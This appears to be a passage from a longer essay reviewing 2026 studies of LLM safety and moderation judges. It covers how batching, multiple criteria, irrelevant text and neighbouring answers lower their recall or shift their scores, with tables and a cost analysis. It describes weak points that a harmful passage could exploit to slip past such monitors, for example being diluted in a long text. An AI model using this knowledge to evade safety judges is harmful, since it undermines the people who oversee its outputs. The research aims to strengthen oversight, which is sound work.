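The two results are compatible because misses and false alarms cancel out in a count. When Llama 3 judged comments one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones, and its other figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 comments with 50 toxic ones, it would catch 49 and wrongly flag about 286. Suppose it flags exactly 50 when it sees the comments in a list. If it still distinguishes toxic comments from harmless ones as well as before, signal detection theory predicts that 35 of the 50 will be toxic. The estimated share would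 be correct, at 5%, but recall would have dropped from 98% to 70%.

The "dilution effect" that Ghorbanpour and Fraser report is a failure to detect harmful sentences, not a milder judgement of them. They mixed separate items, each with its own label, and added no irrelevant facts to any of them. They did not ask the models for severity scores. If asked, the models might have given the highest possible score to a sentence they left off the list. The nearest human parallel is the higher threshold behind the prevalence effect.

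A higher threshold is probably only part of the explanation. Recall also fell as prompts grew longer, even when the share of harmful sentences stayed the same, and the models generally found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of the list than near the end. Rarity alone wouldn't explain these patterns, which suggest that the models also became worse at finding harmful sentences.

All three models in the study were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and are old by the standards of late 2026. Two of them showed the same pattern in prompts of up to 30,000 tokens. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the best current models.

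### Newer models and larger batches

The most relevant test of newer models used harmless material. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of 1 to 1,000. Here, too, the batches mixed separate items. For six of the eight models, accuracy with batches of 100 was within two percentage points of accuracy with single tweets. The accuracy of two small OpenAI models fell by 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. Several models became better at identifying a tweet's topic as batches grew, perhaps because seeing other tweets made the boundaries between categories clearer.

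These results offer only limited reassurance for safety work. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that misses all of them loses only two percentage points of accuracy. Pipal and colleagues' main yes-or-no question was whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation, and 59% of the tweets were, so relevant tweets were not rare. A developer who wants to know whether batching hides rare harm would have to measure recall on harmful items rather than overall accuracy.

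The safe batch size also depends on the task. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), three Qwen3 models kept most of their accuracy in batches of fewer than 16 news items or fewer than eight mathematics problems, but accuracy fell sharply in larger batches. Checking a long answer for a subtly wrong dose may be more like the mathematics task than the news task, so the limit for safety judges could be low.

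### Several criteria at once

Developers can also batch the questions they ask about a single response. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied judges that check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. The judge received either one criterion per call or the whole list at once. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct.

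Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, marked more criteria as met, both correctly and incorrectly. This increase was largest for criteria early or in the middle of the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

Whether a permissive judge is lenient about harm depends on the wording. If the criterion is "warns against combining the two products", a wrong "met" hides a danger. If it is "recommends an unsafe dose", a wrong "met" is a false alarm. The reward formula in the study allows for both kinds, because a criterion can have a negative weight:

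reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Zhang and colleagues then trained small language models on these rewards. The models learned from differences among the rewards for eight responses to the same question, so they learned nothing from a question when all eight rewards were equal. Batching the criteria made such ties more common in all eight settings. Models trained with batched judging had the better average score in only six of 16 comparisons, although many of the differences were small.

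A longer prompt may distract the judge, which would be closer to dilution, or answering many questions at once may simply be harder. Pipal and colleagues separated these explanations. Seven of their eight models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points of accuracy when asked 25 questions about each tweet instead of one. The researchers then tested a prompt of the same length with only four questions, filling the rest with background on the history of content moderation. All the models did as well with this prompt as they had with four questions and no filler. The irrelevant text had done no measurable damage, so the extra questions had caused the loss. But that text was part of the instructions and didn't describe any of the tweets, whereas the detail about tennis described Robert himself.

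### Irrelevant facts about the case being judged

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the original experiments because it added irrelevant facts to the description of a patient, so the mixture was within a single text. The judges saw two incomplete descriptions and had to say which one contained enough information for a decision.

The decisions followed medical scoring rules, so each pair had a provably correct answer. One rule estimates stroke risk by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the missing facts can't change the result. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score from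 one to four points, so the case is undecidable.

The researchers then added a short irrelevant sentence, such as one about a drug allergy, to one of the two descriptions. In other versions, they added a relevant fact that did not make the undecidable case decidable. The table shows how often two of the five models chose the wrong case.

| Model and setting | Nothing added | Irrelevant text in decidable case | Irrelevant text in undecidable case | Relevant fact in undecidable case |
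|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34.2% | 47.5% | 26.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum reasoning | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 42.5% | 55.8% | 39.2% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 12.5% | 14.2% | 13.3% | 23.3% |

When language models answered without reasoning, they judged a case less decidable if it contained irrelevant text. They therefore made more errors on decidable cases and fewer on undecidable ones. This resembles dilution, since a useless fact about a patient made the useful facts seem less sufficient for a decision. It is also clearly a mistake, whereas nobody could show that the predictions about Robert were mistaken.

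Letting the models reason before they answered removed most of the effect of a short irrelevant sentence, though Opus 4.5 still showed some dilution when the irrelevant text doubled or quadrupled the length of the description. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, by contrast, students who thought in more complex ways tended to show more dilution. The difference may come from the task, since a model reasoning about stroke risk can add up the points from a list that doesn't include the allergy, whereas the students had no such list. Most safety judgements have no points to add up either, so reasoning may protect a safety judge from dilution less than it protected these models.

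Reasoning also did less to prevent the errors caused by the relevant fact. Even at the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.5 made nearly twice as many errors when the undecidable case included one more useful detail. It seems to have treated having more relevant information as having enough to decide. A safety judge that makes the same mistake might pass a dangerous procedure because it includes several sensible precautions, none of which makes it safe.

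### One altered sentence in a document

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether judges average, in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They changed one sentence in a Wikipedia passage, for instance by inserting a "not", and asked seven models to rate how similar the new version was to the original, from 0 to 100. The passages had up to 19 sentences, so the mixture was again within a single text.

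If a judge averages over k sentences with equal weight, gives each unchanged sentence 100 and gives the altered one v, its score is

(100(k − 1) + v) / k.

With v at 0, averaging predicts a score of 50 for a two-sentence passage and about 95 for a 19-sentence one. All seven models did give longer passages higher scores on average. GPT-4o's scores were below the predicted ones at nearly every length, so the altered sentence counted for more than an equal share. Scores from Gemini 3.7 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6 stayed above the predicted ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly perfect scores to 19-sentence passages whose middle sentence had been changed to mean the opposite.

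These scores aren't necessarily wrong. A long passage with one changed sentence is very similar to the original, and the researchers don't say what the right score would be. The danger is in using such a score to answer a different question. A contract in which one "and" has become "or" may be 95% similar to the original and still bind somebody to something they never agreed to. An overall safety score has the same weakness if the judge treats it as an average and the developer reads it as a worst case.

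The content of the surrounding text mattered as well as its length. When Aksoy and colleagues put the altered sentence among sentences from an unrelated article, similarity scores were higher than among related sentences in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of change, by up to 9.7 points. They suggest that a related passage can contradict the altered sentence and make the change more serious. If harm scores work the same way, a dangerous instruction would affect the score less among unrelated paragraphs than among accurate advice on the same subject. Using different definitions of similarity in the prompt changed the size of the effects but not their direction, so rewording the question may not remove them.

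### Safety judges that barely react

Alloula and colleagues tested safety judgements directly by having 13 judges, three of them built for safety work, label requests as safe or unsafe. Many of the requests used slang or referred to events that the judges might not recognise, and human annotators had written short explanations of these. The researchers gave the judges the right explanation, no explanation, or one written for another request. The mismatched explanations added irrelevant text to a single item.

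The irrelevant explanations barely changed most judges' performance. When the slang was new, the right explanations raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) by 0.06. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, and some judges consistently did so more often than others.

This is the best evidence that current safety judges resist irrelevant text, but it has limits. An explanation of somebody else's slang is easier to recognise as out of place than a courteous introduction by the same model that wrote the dangerous passage. Yes-or-no labels also don't record any softening that doesn't cross the cut-off. And the F1 score can stay steady even when individual verdicts change in both directions.

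The judges may also have been stable because they give little weight to anything outside the request. They did about as well with no safety policy in the prompt as with one. When the researchers changed the policy so that more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, only about 5% did. A developer can therefore write the worst-passage rule into the prompt and still get verdicts based on what the judge learned in training. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels "1" and "2" more than doubled the judges' response to the new policies, but they still did not follow them fully.

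### Other answers beside the one being judged

Neighbouring answers can also shift LLM judges' ratings in either direction. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) found this in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* by having six judges rate the same answers twice. The first time, the judge saw only the question and the answer. The second time, it also saw answers attributed to six named people, which were all correct, all incorrect or evenly split. Correct and incorrect material was therefore mixed across responses, while the answer being rated stayed the same.

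On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. The estimated shift was 0.637 on the logistic scale, enough to change an even chance of a high rating to 65% beside correct answers and 35% beside wrong ones. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, shifted the opposite way. The sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, hardly shifted on these questions but behaved like Mistral on two other sets.

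Other people's answers are relevant because they can help a judge work out what is true, so none of this is dilution. But it means a developer can't correct for neighbouring answers by applying the same adjustment to every judge. An average over several judges might show no effect even if each judge's ratings were wrong.

Earlier scores can also influence a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), adding the score and other details of a previous evaluation to the prompt lowered the new scores of seven out of eight models. A developer can avoid this by leaving that information out.

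Guerra and colleagues also found that putting the right answer in the prompt helps judges grade answers to factual questions. Without it, four of the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled, from 1.59 to 3.30 points. A safety judge could be given a verified statement of which doses or combinations are dangerous, at least where experts agree.

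### What separate judgements cost

Batching saves money because the judge has to process the instructions only once. If the instructions have I tokens, each item has x, and a batch contains b items, the input per item is

I / b + x.

If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each tweet takes 50, judging tweets separately uses 1,050 tokens per tweet, while judging them in batches of 25 uses 90, or 91% fewer. For model responses of 1,000 tokens, the figures are 2,000 and 1,040, or only 48% fewer. Batching therefore reduces token use by the smallest percentage on long responses, where a judge has the most text to search for a dangerous passage.

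Judging items separately can still be cheap. Pipal and colleagues estimate that coding 100,000 tweets on four questions costs about $337 with a mid-priced model and 400,000 separate calls, or less than a tenth of a cent per judgement. Putting 25 tweets and all four questions in each call brings the total below $50. Longer responses or a more expensive judge model would raise both totals.

With large batches, the model also sometimes returns no usable labels, which raises the effective cost of labeling. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) reports the following results for a classification task. The last column divides the cost by the share of items that received a label.

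| Items per batch | F1 score | Cost | Items without a label | Cost adjusted for missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $7.00 | 2.9% | $7.21 |
| 20 | 82% | $4.80 | 3.8% | $4.99 |
| 30 | 82% | $4.10 | 6.3% | $4.38 |
| 40 | 82% | $3.70 | 8.0% | $4.02 |
| 50 | 83% | $3.40 | 41.5% | $5.81 |

Batches of 50 no longer look cheapest once missing labels are counted. In safety work, if a system passes unlabelled responses by default, each missing label could mean a missed harmful output.

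Judging texts one at a time isn't always more accurate. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with more than one text per call in over half of the set-ups. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models missed few harmful sentences when judging them one at a time, but wrongly flagged a great many harmless ones. When harm was rare, the models performed slightly better overall with a list on two of the three datasets.

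A developer who mainly wants to avoid misses could accept the false alarms and check them afterwards. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments with 50 toxic ones, Llama 3 flags about 335 when it judges comments one at a time. A stronger judge or a person would then read a third of the comments, and the first pass would have missed only one toxic comment. On hate speech, which is harder to recognise, the same model missed 11% even when it judged comments one at a time, so the first pass would miss five or six out of 50.
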